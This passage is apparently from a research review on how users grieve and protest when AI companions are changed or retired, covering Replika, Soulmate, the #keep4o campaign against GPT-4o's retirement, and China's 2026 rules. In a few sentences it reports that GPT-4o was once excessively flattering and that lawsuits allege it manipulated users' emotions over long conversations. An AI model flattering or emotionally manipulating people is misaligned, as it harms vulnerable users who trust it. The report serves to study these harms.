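The best-documented case began on 2 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order restricting Replika's use of personal data in Italy. According to IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, so it could not effectively identify children. Replika's developer, Luka, also couldn't use a contract to justify collecting children's data, because minors in Italy cannot legally enter into one. Reuters' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023) reported on 3 February that the authority was also worried about emotionally fragile people.

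Luka had 20 days to satisfy the regulator or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for everyone, including paying adults in countries the order did not cover.

Without warning, companions that had always gone along with sexual messages began answering them with "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues note that users were reportedly unsure why this had happened or how long it would last. Many wrote on Reddit and Discord that they were in crisis and felt rejected, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. People on the free version, who had never had erotic roleplay, also complained that their companion's personality had changed.

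On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version, with erotic roleplay restored. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

The regulator's case took much longer. The European Data Protection Board dates the final decision to 10 April 2025, and Garante privacy announced a €5 million fine on 19 May. The authority found that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age verification. An appeal was pending when it announced the fine. Reports conflict on whether Italians can use the app. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* described it in May 2025 as operating again, but Boles wrote in September 2026 that it remained banned.

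Two years after the order, the Garante also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient in several respects. Adults around the world had suddenly lost part of a relationship after an order meant largely to protect children in Italy. The regulator had good reason to act, but these accounts of its order don't explain why Luka had to make the change overnight in other countries.

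### What users wrote after two updates

De Freitas's 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* uses 54,861 Reddit posts to compare this update with the arrival of GPT-5. The table shows the main results Boles reports.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts in the 30 days before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts in the 30 days after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts with mental health terms, among those expressing attachment-related loss | About 20% | About 15% |

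The bottom row shows that a fifth of the posts expressing the loss of an attachment also used terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope". It does not show how common such terms were across all posts, or how many Replika users became ill. Someone may call an update depressing without having depression, and the count misses anyone in real danger who posts nothing.

For the group's 2024 working paper on Replika, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users, written in January and February 2023, from every subreddit with "replika" in its name. A search for phrases such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone" found 4 posts before the update (0.13%) and 63 after it (0.65%). The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious effects such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, so automatic methods pick up many irrelevant posts. However,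 32 of the 100 attributed a struggle to changes in the companion.

Negativity clearly rose after the update in both papers, but the papers differ on how much. The daily averages in the working paper imply that about 25% of posts were negative before the update and 38% after it. The published study's figure for after the update matches, but its figure for before is only 13%. The researchers may have used a different classifier or selected posts differently.

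The update fairly clearly caused the rise, because De Freitas and colleagues found no similar change in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. But posts per day also rose from 93 to 374, and many of the extra posts may have come from people who wrote only because they were upset. In that case, the share of negative posts could have risen sharply even if most users hardly minded the update.

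Some of the anger was about money. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. A person can both grieve for a partner and want a refund, but a developer who reads every angry post as grief will overestimate the harm. In 60 of 100 posts that a program had classified as sad, users linked their sadness to changes in the companion. In the other 40, they linked it to losing the companion altogether.

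### Surveys and experiments on identity

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed users directly because forum posts cannot show how losing a companion compares with other losses. In one survey, 101 members of Replika subreddits rated their relationship with their companion and seven others, including those with a colleague, a close friend and a favourite brand. They rated Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member on closeness, support and satisfaction. The respondents were probably more isolated than most people, since they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands.

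For a second survey, the researchers recruited 120 users through Luka's own forum and Discord channel, with help from the company's chief executive. The users imagined that various things they valued no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, they rated their expected mourning at 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. But they expected to be no more disappointed about losing Replika than about losing their favourite app. These ratings support the idea that users feel more than a customer's annoyance, at least when they imagine the loss.

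The researchers then ran two experiments with people recruited through Prolific who used various companion apps. They asked each person to imagine one of several updates, chosen at random, and to rate how much they would mourn.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First (320 users) | Companion unchanged | 8.5 |
| | Companion unchanged, with an option to go back | 16.2 |
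| | Companion turns cold | 50.6 |
| | Companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39.0 |
| Second (302 users) | Companion unchanged | 13.9 |
| | Companion understands language and emotion better | 21.4 |
| | Companion can talk to thousands of users at once and love hundreds | 40.0 |

Being able to return to the earlier version reduced how much people expected to mourn a companion that had turned cold, but they still expected to mourn it much more than an unchanged one. When nothing had changed, the option slightly increased expected mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. The second experiment suggests that even a technical improvement can hurt users. Participants agreed that a companion in love with 600 other people was technically more capable, but few users would be glad to learn this about their own companion.

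In both experiments, people who felt that the update had replaced their original companion expected to mourn more. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that perceived loss of identity causes the mourning. This is plausible, but the experiments cannot show which feeling came first because participants answered both sets of questions on the same page. Another study found that removing a companion's facial expressions disrupted its identity less than making it cold or removing erotic roleplay did.

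Because the researchers assigned the updates at random, the differences between groups are good evidence that the kind of update matters. The participants were less committed than typical forum members. In the first experiment, 77% had no subscription, and a majority thought of their companion as a friend. The main weakness is that no participant lost anything, and people can misjudge how they would feel if they did. A survey rating is also little evidence of how long grief would last.

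### The Soulmate shutdown

Users of the companion app Soulmate lost their companions when it closed in September 2023. They realised a few days in advance that the app was in trouble, so they had time to say goodbye. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, noticed them discussing it online. She got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours and posted a request for participants.

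Banks surveyed 60 people affected by the closure, according to Syracuse University's iSchool. A few were disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Many described the closure, literally or metaphorically, as the loss of a person. Some described losing a whole household. One user, whose family with the companion included a dog, wrote, "She is dead along with the family we created," according to Syracuse University's *The Rise of AI Companionship*.

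Banks told Scientific American that the users she talked to knew their companion was not a real person but considered their feelings about the connection real. Explaining to a grieving user that the companion was only software would therefore tell them nothing new.

Psychologists use the term "disenfranchised grief" for mourning that other people dismiss as illegitimate. Banks worries that people who lose an AI companion may grieve deeply without any support. Many Soulmate users turned to forums, where others had suffered the same loss and understood that it mattered.

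Her study shows that a few days' notice does not prevent grief. It does not show whether notice reduces grief, because she had no comparison group of users who lost their companions without warning. The participants had also answered a request on a forum, which people who were less upset and simply switched to another app were less likely to see.

### How users explain the loss

The same update can leave one user grieving for weeks and another mildly irritated. To find out why, the MIT team studied how people explained what had happened. They collected posts from r/CharacterAI, r/Replika, r/Chatbots, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/AIRelationships, of which 307,717 still had text to analyse. About 84% of these came from r/CharacterAI.

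The number of posts about endings is probably much lower than the more than 80,000 that Poonsiriwong and colleagues report. A language model flagged 86,551 posts as possibly about discontinuation. In an earlier test on 500 posts, it had flagged 68, and the researchers agreed with 41 of those. It then flagged 28% of the full collection, twice the share it had flagged in the test. The researchers' conclusions come from reading about 800 posts, mostly from the flagged set.

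The researchers used grounded theory, building categories from the posts as they read instead of testing a hypothesis set in advance. They sampled about 100 posts at a time until two rounds in a row produced nothing new. They did not try to measure how common each experience was.

They found that many users thought of the companion as separate from the technology it ran on. Some even distinguished it from the underlying model, which they saw as a stock chatbot that sometimes interrupted their partner. This lets users blame the company for a change while staying loyal to the companion. The table summarises which responses tended to go with which explanations.

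| What the user thinks changed | How the user sees the companion | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The company interfered | Intact, but trapped or silenced | Repeated repairs and requests for workarounds |
| The companion itself changed | A different person | Looking back and mourning |
| The model changed, and the companion with it | Inseparable from the old model | Accepting that it will not return |
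| The user chose to leave | Part of a relationship that has ended | Moving on, with fewer attempts to restore it |

Reactions also varied with how human-like the companion seemed to users. Users who gave it a name, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner tended to write about heartbreak, while those who treated it more like a tool asked whether anyone else was having the same problem. The link is believable but partly circular, because the researchers judged both human-likeness and grief from the same posts, and a phrase like "I miss my husband" counts towards both.

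The most worrying responses came from people who thought the change was reversible. They restored saved conversations, adjusted instructions, moved the companion elsewhere and started again when it drifted. One user kept loading old letters and memories into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain."

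These repairs may be so hard to give up because a language model's replies vary, and some will sound just like the old companion by chance. After a good reply, users have reason to think the next attempt might work, and they can never conclude from a bad one that the companion is gone for good. Poonsiriwong and colleagues connect this to ambiguous loss, psychologist Pauline Boss's term for a loss that someone can neither confirm nor rule out, as when a person goes missing. A chatbot that still answers to the same name creates a similar uncertainty.

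Forums can help with grief but also prolong uncertainty about whether the companion will return. A member who posts about losing a companion may get sympathy from people who understand, along with suggestions for bringing it back. Hope is sometimes justified, as in 2023, when Replika users who had joined early enough could get the old version back after seven weeks.

This seems to conflict with the experiment in which the option to go back reduced mourning. The difference is probably that the company in the experiment offered a way back that worked. Users in the MIT study were trying to build one themselves and had no way of knowing whether they could.

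### Endings that users choose

People who ended the relationship themselves more often moved on. They knew who had made the decision, and that it was final if they stuck to it. One user made it a rule not to go back, send "one last message" or look for a replacement character, and made sure not to face the breakup alone. Another said her companion had helped her realise she was transgender and given her the confidence to come out. She left because she wanted to live that life offline, and wrote the community a farewell post.

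Leaving can be hard even for people who choose to. The study opens with a married man who had deleted his chat app because he was spending too much time in a role-play world, and who wrote that he felt empty and broken. The recovery forums also contain many accounts of people who chose to quit and then relapsed, but none of those forums was among the five in the study.

Cause and effect are also unclear. People may leave when they already have new friends, less need for the companion or enough support to manage without it, and any of these would help them recover. A company therefore cannot assume that prompting other users to leave will give them the same outcome. The paper is also inconsistent about repair attempts. Its text describes fewer of them after endings that users chose, but a summary table lists repeated repair as a common response to those endings too. The general finding is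 a reasonable hypothesis that needs a study that follows people over time.

### Proposals for better endings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no major platform that had deliberately designed an ending for companion relationships. They designed screens for an imaginary app in which the companion is a cloud, because people already expect clouds to form and drift away. When a shy user makes contact with a friend, the app suggests that the relationship with the companion may have served its purpose. The companion can also propose an ending, telling the user that the skills they have practised will stay with them. A group ritual is then held to acknowledge that the companion mattered, while making clear that it was not real.

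Other screens help the user look ahead, with the aim of treating a companion as preparation for human relationships. The app reviews what the user has achieved with other people, suggests contacting an old friend and lets them write the message there and then. Role-play is clearly labelled and has an exit button, and afterwards the app prompts the user to consider how they might apply what they practised.

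The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested any of these designs, and some of their own evidence suggests how the designs could go wrong. Users in the study described being heartbroken when a companion appeared to end the relationship, so a companion that suggests parting, even kindly, could feel like another rejection. The designs also assume that the user has other people to turn to. Someone without accepting family or friends might lose the only place where they can talk about their sexuality or gender. The researchers recognise this, and they also note that their theories of grief come from Western psychology and may not suit users elsewhere.

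Their advice for companies is less ambitious and more useful, and it does not require a company to decide that a user ought to move on. They recommend that a company work with grief specialists before an update to assess how users are likely to interpret it. The company should also explain early on that companions depend on technology that may change, let users export their conversations in an open format, and introduce changes gradually, perhaps by running the old and new models side by side.

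Exports also carry a risk, because the user caught in the cycle of repair was loading this kind of archive into a chatbot. That risk does not justify withholding people's own conversations from them, but a company could present the file as a record to keep, without implying that it will bring the companion back.

### One update, announced in three ways

Suppose a companion app replaces its model on 1 March. The new model is less affectionate and declines romantic role-play, and the company does not plan to bring the old one back.

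If an update comes with no notice, a user opens the app, writes the usual greeting and gets a cool reply. They may think they have said something wrong, or that the companion has stopped loving them. When they learn about the update from a forum, they still don't know whether it is permanent, so they try to reverse it. The Replika case is the closest evidence for this. The experiment with a companion that turned cold also supports the prediction of distress, but it doesn't isolate the effect of surprise, because none of the imagined updates came with a warning.

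**With notice and export**, the company announces on 1 February what will change, why and that it will be permanent, and gives users a way to download their conversations. The user may still grieve, but they know who is responsible and have less reason to spend March looking for a fix. Two real cases offer hints about the value of notice:

- OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, and negative posts rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 25 for Replika. But most people don't use ChatGPT for companionship, and the updates removed different things. Advertising a new model is also not the same as warning people that their companion will change.
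- When China's new rules took effect in July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen ended its companion feature at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, as Sixth Tone reports. Comparing the two groups of users would be a better test of notice, although the servers of Doubao and its sister app were not connected, which may have made moving harder.

**With a farewell period**, the company also keeps the old model available alongside the new one until 31 March. Users can say goodbye, finish a story they had started or get used to the new model. Soulmate users had a farewell period of a few days, and many still grieved deeply. The experiment with an option to go back is encouraging, but that option had no time limit, and temporary access might work differently. Some users would spend the month saying goodbye, while others might spend it trying to copy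 the companion.

A farewell period would be a mistake if the old model were encouraging delusions or self-harm, because users would be exposed to it for longer. In other cases, notice and export seem worth providing even on this limited evidence. Both take little to provide, and finding out by accident seems unlikely to be better for anyone. The case for adding a farewell period is less clear.

A company could settle that question by giving every adult user notice and a data export, then randomly choosing half of them to keep the old model for an extra month. Researchers would measure grief, sleep and contact with friends before the announcement, and again one and three months after each person lost access, including people who had left the app. If they measured everyone on the same dates instead, the group with the extra month would seem to be coping better only because they had lost access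 more recently or still had it.

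## Organised protest against model retirements

Some users who lose a companion campaign to get it back. To organise, grieving users have to find each other, agree on who is to blame and turn their loss into a demand that someone could meet. In a model retirement, a developer withdraws a model from a service that keeps running. This makes organising easier than most losses do, because everyone loses the model on the same day, and one company made the decision and could reverse it.

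*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions to the arrival of GPT-5, quotes a Japanese commenter who wrote of losing something "like a friend of my heart" and crying all morning. In the same comment, the writer asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again.

Many users who mourn a companion never protest. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, lost hers in July 2026, when Chinese platforms removed user-made characters. She read other users' posts and understood their anger, but she told Jiang Outong (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"), that you can't go and fight a big company.

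### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On launch day, Sam Altman posted "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. OpenAI later became concerned about users' attachment to the model, and campaigners cited the post as evidence that the company had invited it.

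On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from the menu. During the launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users flooded Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit, and within days paying subscribers could select GPT-4o again. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article on the first 14 months of the campaign, calls this the campaign's only victory. It was conditional, because Altman said OpenAI would watch usage of the older models before deciding how long to keep them.

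In late September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering when they wrote about their feelings. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, and presented this as a safety measure. Campaigners began demanding an end to the switching as well as continued access to GPT-4o.

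On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. According to OpenAI, that feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The campaign says the two weeks' warning broke Altman's October promise of plenty of notice.

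Campaigners also object to OpenAI's 0.1% figure. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from that February, argues that free users could not select the model and that the service kept moving paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. Both points matter if OpenAI counted all its users. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. The campaign estimates that OpenAI has about 800 million users, which would make 0.1% about 800,000 people a day. That is a lot of people to disappoint, but it may still be too few to justify maintaining a separate model. OpenAI's notice doesn't specify how many users the percentage represents or what share of subscribers they were.

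OpenAI was also under pressure from people who thought GPT-4o was dangerous. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model excessively flattering. Families began suing the company that August, and 量子位 reports that claimants filed seven more lawsuits in November, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. GPT-4o was also the model used in most of the delusional users' chat logs for which researchers could identify the model. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its retirement notice, so it is unclear how much they influenced the decision.

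### What protesters wrote in the first nine days

The most detailed study of the first protest is Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Lai collected every public English-language post on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, apart from advertisements. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Just over half of those accounts posted once, while the ten most active wrote 28.1% of the posts. Nearly half of the 598 replies were addressed to Altman or OpenAI.

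Two researchers read all the posts and coded what each expressed. About 27% showed relational attachment, meaning the writer treated the model as a companion or friend, and 13% showed practical dependence, such as having built the model into their work. About 6% showed both.

The 13% of posts that Lai counts as practical probably overstates how much of the protest was about work. Only 55 posts (3.7%) received the productivity code. Most of the rest seem to come from the "personal relevance" code, which covers feeling respected, validated and understood, and many of these would fit just as well under attachment. Some users did lose a working tool, including one who called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business".

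Lai also wanted to know why grieving users began to talk about rights. A program searched the posts for words about losing a choice, such as "suddenly changed" and "forced", and separately for words about rights, such as "consent" and "user control". The post counts in the first two rows below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Wording about lost choice | Posts | Share with rights language |
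|---|---|---|
| None | About 1,399 | 14.9% |
| Any | About 83 | 27.7% |
| Strongest only ("forced", "dictated") | 31 | 51.6% |

Words of grief and betrayal showed no clear pattern of this kind. Lai explains the pattern as reactance, the tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom. People who felt OpenAI had forced the change on them would then be more likely to claim a right than just to mourn.

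The explanation is plausible, but it rests on very few posts. The 51.6% figure represents 16 of the 31 most strongly worded posts about lost choice. The other 50 or so posts that mentioned lost choice used rights language no more often than posts that didn't mention it. Ten accounts wrote more than a quarter of the material, so a few prolific writers could have produced much of the difference. Lai calls the result for the strongest wording suggestive.

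The program also found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers thought described a loss of choice. Lai kept the two word lists separate so that a post could not count twice for the same phrase, but the published examples include "removed without consent" in one list and "consent" in the other. If the program matched words as those examples suggest, this overlap produced some of the association.

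Because the study is cross-sectional and doesn't follow people over time, it could not show that feeling forced made anyone talk about rights, even with perfect measurement. Someone who already believed in users' rights might choose the word "forced" for that reason. The study also can't show why people joined the protest, since everyone in it had already used the hashtag. It has no data on users who grieved elsewhere, preferred GPT-5 or hardly noticed the change.

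### A longer record of the hashtag

Wu's study covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Their 6,270 authors wrote nearly ten posts each on average. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts by main theme, any reason given for keeping GPT-4o and any demand.

About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to analyse gave a reason. In 36.7% of these, users cited trust or an ongoing relationship, in 30.6% the model's style and the quality of its answers, in 29.3% users' rights and in 28.2% the lack of an equivalent. A post could have two reasons. The demands were more political than the reasons. In 46.3% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42.1% they wanted access to the model. Only 1.1% included a request for compensation or another specific remedy.

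Protesters had therefore moved from asking for a model's return to disputing how the company makes decisions. Wu's exact percentages are less certain. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts, and agreement between one human reader and a majority of five models was moderate to good. The campaign's own case file (#Keep4o Community, May 2026) analyses the same number of posts from the same months, but counts 4,951 that gave a trusted relationship as a reason, while Wu counts 8,403 in a similar category. The two analyses are probably not independent, and the gap shows how much such counts depend on coding rules.

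The case file also gives figures of more than 300,000 posts in the movement's first three weeks and over a million in all, but doesn't show how it got either number. Reposts, replies and posts without the hashtag could explain some of the difference from Wu's total. The number of people is more informative than the number of posts, and 6,270 accounts would be less than 1% of the 800,000 daily users in the calculation above.

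### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when a product or organisation gets worse, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in order to change it). Research on social media platforms has found that voice is more likely to turn into collective protest when leaving is difficult and the company makes decisions alone. Leaving is easy for someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes.

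Users who believe that a companion exists only in GPT-4o do not think they can move it to another service. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote. Another service could be given Rui's name and memories, but to this user the result would be a different person. Once OpenAI withdrew the model, the user would lose Rui whether they stayed with ChatGPT or left, so the only way to keep him was to change OpenAI's mind. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship" and suggests that companies could ease the conflict by offering archives, continued access to old models or ways to carry a relationship over to a new one.

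The same belief weakens users' bargaining position. A company has more reason to listen to customers who might leave, but these customers could not leave without giving up what they were trying to keep. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), dated three days before the retirement, threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" if OpenAI did not meet its demands by the end of 12 February. By then, users were about to lose the model whether or not they cancelled. This made the threat believable, but OpenAI could expect to lose many of those subscriptions after the retirement anyway.

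Users who saw a companion as portable could still move it to another service, like the Toronto interviewees who had changed services. GPT-4o also remained available through OpenAI's API, which developers pay to use in their own software. In October 2026, a supporter called BlueBeba was still using it for live video conversations. Using the API requires some technical skill or a third-party app, and it does not by itself restore a companion's saved memories.

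Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives. That fits Lai's explanation, but people who had found an alternative had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. A survey of everyone who used GPT-4o in July 2025 would show how many protested, switched or did neither.

### The campaign since February 2026

The main petition, which asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, began in April 2025, before the model was first removed. It passed 20,000 signatures after the January notice, and razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o* reported more than 22,000 after the retirement. Growth then slowed considerably, and the petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026.

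Petitions with more ambitious demands attracted far fewer signatures. *Save GPT-4o*, which called on OpenAI to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), had 472 by October. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026) reports that a similar petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, had 1,234 the day after the retirement. That petition describes GPT-4o as a lifeline for neurodivergent users and urges supporters to file complaints under American disability law. Xing Ying's *Preserve GPT-4o as Global AI Heritage*, which shows 1,233 signatures, asks governments and the UN to help pay for a preservation fund of $500 million to $1 billion a year. The totals can't be added together to count supporters, because one person may have signed all three.

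On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards, hundreds of paper cranes and printed messages about how GPT-4o had helped users. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the model's March 2025 version. It argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. Those ratings don't cover the harm alleged in the lawsuits, that the model manipulated people who confided in it. If the weights were published, OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model from anyone.

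The coalition also asked OpenAI to promise not to delete GPT-4o. Anthropic had already made a similar commitment in November 2025, saying it would preserve the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists. According to 量子位, the campaign's demands kept shrinking, from giving the model back to not destroying it, and OpenAI had answered none of the later ones. OpenAI is also ending API access to GPT-4o. It was due to switch off the oldest version on 23 October, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says the rest will follow in January 2027.

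The campaign also took its case to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a supporter's post on Google's developer forum, the dialogue's database of written submissions includes one from #Keep4o about the abrupt retirement of models and the effects on users' trust and access. The post makes the same argument for keeping Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reply recommended the official feedback form.

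The submission places the campaign in a public record but does not indicate UN support. Davies (2026) explains in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the dialogue's co-chairs had invited written contributions. About 1,600 arrived, according to the opening session in the UN's *Setting the Scene*.

### Surveys by the campaign

Campaigners said OpenAI had published nothing about how losing GPT-4o affected people, so they ran their own survey. It opened in December 2025, and the case file credits it to Duchesne, a doctoral candidate at the University of Saskatchewan, and S. Xu. The press release reports 604 respondents, while the case file lists 645. The researchers prepared their findings for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware.

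The results strongly favour GPT-4o. Three quarters of respondents said their human relationships had improved while they had stable access to it, and 1% said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used it to cope with a disability or health condition, 47% said their therapist viewed this positively and none reported a negative view. Everyone who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs.

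Neither the case file nor the press release explains how the researchers recruited respondents. Both describe the survey as a community project, so many respondents probably came through the campaign's channels. Users who had switched happily to GPT-5, or whom GPT-4o had harmed, would be much less likely to see the survey or want to complete it. The researchers used screening questions and attention checks, which catch careless answers but don't correct for the absence of these users. Selection bias is a simpler explanation for the unanimity about GPT-5.2 than every disabled user having had the same experience.

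The press release also says the improvement in people's lives was comparable to that from antidepressants. It bases this comparison on R², which measures how much of the variation in people's answers a statistical model accounts for, not the effect of a treatment. To estimate GPT-4o's effect, the researchers would have needed a comparison group and measurements taken before people started using it. They relied instead on people's memories of that time.

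The campaign's other main evidence is an online library of more than 1,300 testimonies. One person says their irritable bowel syndrome disappeared after two weeks with GPT-4o, and an injured musician says the model made it possible to write again. These accounts can show what people valued, but the library exists to record successes. Together, the survey and testimonies make a reasonable case that some disabled people relied heavily on GPT-4o, but they can't show how many did or whether other users came to more harm.

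The press release overstates Lai's findings as well. It says the study "proves" the uprising was mathematically predictable, and that users are twice as likely to join the resistance if OpenAI violates their agency. But Lai compared wording in posts by people who were already protesting.

Campaigners' complaints about the newer models need separate testing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, tested such claims and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Users may still be right that the newer models feel different, since warmth depends on style as well as on recognising what someone feels.

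### China's rules and the removals of July 2026

Chinese users faced a similar loss when the country's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Jiang, the measures prohibit services from pandering excessively to users, encouraging emotional dependence or addiction, or damaging people's real relationships. They also forbid services from offering minors virtual partners, relatives or other intimate relationships.

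That ban on virtual partners applies to minors, but the same day at least two leading platforms removed human-like characters made by users of any age. Deleting them all was probably easier than checking ages and deciding which characters encouraged dependence. Xiaojing, a graduate student, saw the notice on 3 July, after almost two years of talking to a character from her favourite game. The platform offered to transfer selected messages to a separate app, but not hers, because another user had created the character. She tried to rebuild it elsewhere, but its replies were incoherent.

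Users shared their chats publicly, called the companies heartless and filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer websites. Some told others to refuse the official transfer and gave the replacement app bad reviews. Users also discussed lawsuits, and supposed insiders spread unconfirmed rumours that the removal was temporary. One man ordered 500 grams of fresh cow dung for delivery to a founder's address. A month later, the platforms had not responded publicly.

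Many of these protesters had joined because they were attached to their characters, but they denied being emotionally dependent on them and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property". Jiang reports that they hoped to appear more rational and win support from outsiders. Several users had faced contempt when people found out about their relationships, and one woman's mother thought she was delusional. The rules gave them another reason to avoid the subject, because a user who complained of heartbreak would be describing the dependence that the government wanted to prevent.

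The property argument has some force. Zhan Wei, for example, spent three days adjusting her character's personality, vocabulary and tone of voice, down to the stress on particular syllables. A user who has done that much work can reasonably ask for a copy of it. But her character came from a game, whose owner may have a better claim to it, and Xiaojing had not made hers at all. Even if a user owned the description of a character, the company would not have to keep running the model that plays it. The argument is a much stronger case for letting users export their data than for restoring the service.

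American protesters faced stigma too, and 12.9% of the posts that made demands in Wu's study objected to that stigma. But the protesters tended to defend the relationship openly or describe GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, and no law like the Chinese measures required OpenAI to discourage dependence.

### Why one protest won six months

The table compares these cases with the removal of erotic roleplay from Replika.

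| Removal | Notice | Pressure against restoring it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic roleplay, February 2023 | None | Order from Italy's regulator | Restored after seven weeks for people who had joined before the change |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None, according to the campaign | Little that is publicly known | Restored for subscribers within days, for six months |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Lawsuits; low reported use | No return |
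| User-made companions in China, July 2026 | 12 days for one user | National rules | No return by mid-August |

The size of the protest does not explain these results. In Wu's data, posting about GPT-4o peaked in February 2026, when the campaign lost, and was lower in August 2025, when it won. Many of the petition's signatures also came too late to help.

How easily OpenAI could reverse its decision probably mattered more. In August 2025, it had only just removed GPT-4o and could restore it quickly. It could also present this as correcting a mistake, since users had received no warning. By February it had new personality settings to offer and a usage figure to cite. The protest had won a trial period, because Altman made GPT-4o's continued availability depend on how much people used it. Those terms favoured retirement, since OpenAI controlled which model was the default and when the service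 switched users away from the model they had chosen.

Legal pressure seems to make reversal harder, most clearly in China, where platforms might have broken new national rules by restoring the characters. But it does not rule reversal out, since Luka restored erotic roleplay to existing users while still dealing with the Italian regulator. Luka's business depended on people who wanted a companion, many of whom were asking for refunds, whereas OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who wanted something other than a companion.

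Protesters may also have influenced OpenAI without getting what they asked for. The company says their feedback led to warmer successors and more control over tone. Campaigners don't count this as a success, because they found GPT-5.1 colder than the model they had lost.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and all four are known because people protested. A better comparison would include retirements that hardly anyone opposed. For instance, OpenAI withdrew o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o, but the campaign's press release demanded the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, not those of o4-mini.

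Users are also protesting against OpenAI's plan to retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice on 11 December 2026, which the company announced a month in advance. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to keep offering it alongside its replacement, Live. Users have already won it one reprieve, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *ChatGPT users petition OpenAI to spare 'Standard' voice for a second time* (2026), and they complain that Live has a weaker memory and less personality. If OpenAI keeps the voice again despite having given notice, the lack of warning in August 2025 will look like a less important reason for GPT-4o's return.

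## Communities as early-warning sensors

Most members who describe a bad experience with a companion are writing for each other, not petitioning the company, so developers have to look for these accounts. They are worth finding because members may encounter a harm before anyone else notices it. Zhu and colleagues write that online communities "often function as early-warning sensors" for distress and safety failures, but they did not test this. Of the three works they cite for this claim, one proposes a research agenda on AI incidents, one classifies harmful behaviour by companion chatbots, and one concerns forums for Tesla drivers.

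An online community serves as an early-warning sensor when its posts reveal a harm before the developer or a regulator would otherwise learn of it. To be useful, the posts have to change when a product is harming people, and early enough to prevent some of the harm. They also have to stay much the same when nothing is wrong, or staff will learn to ignore the warnings. Someone with the power to change the product also has to act on them.

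### A search of 5.7 million Reddit posts

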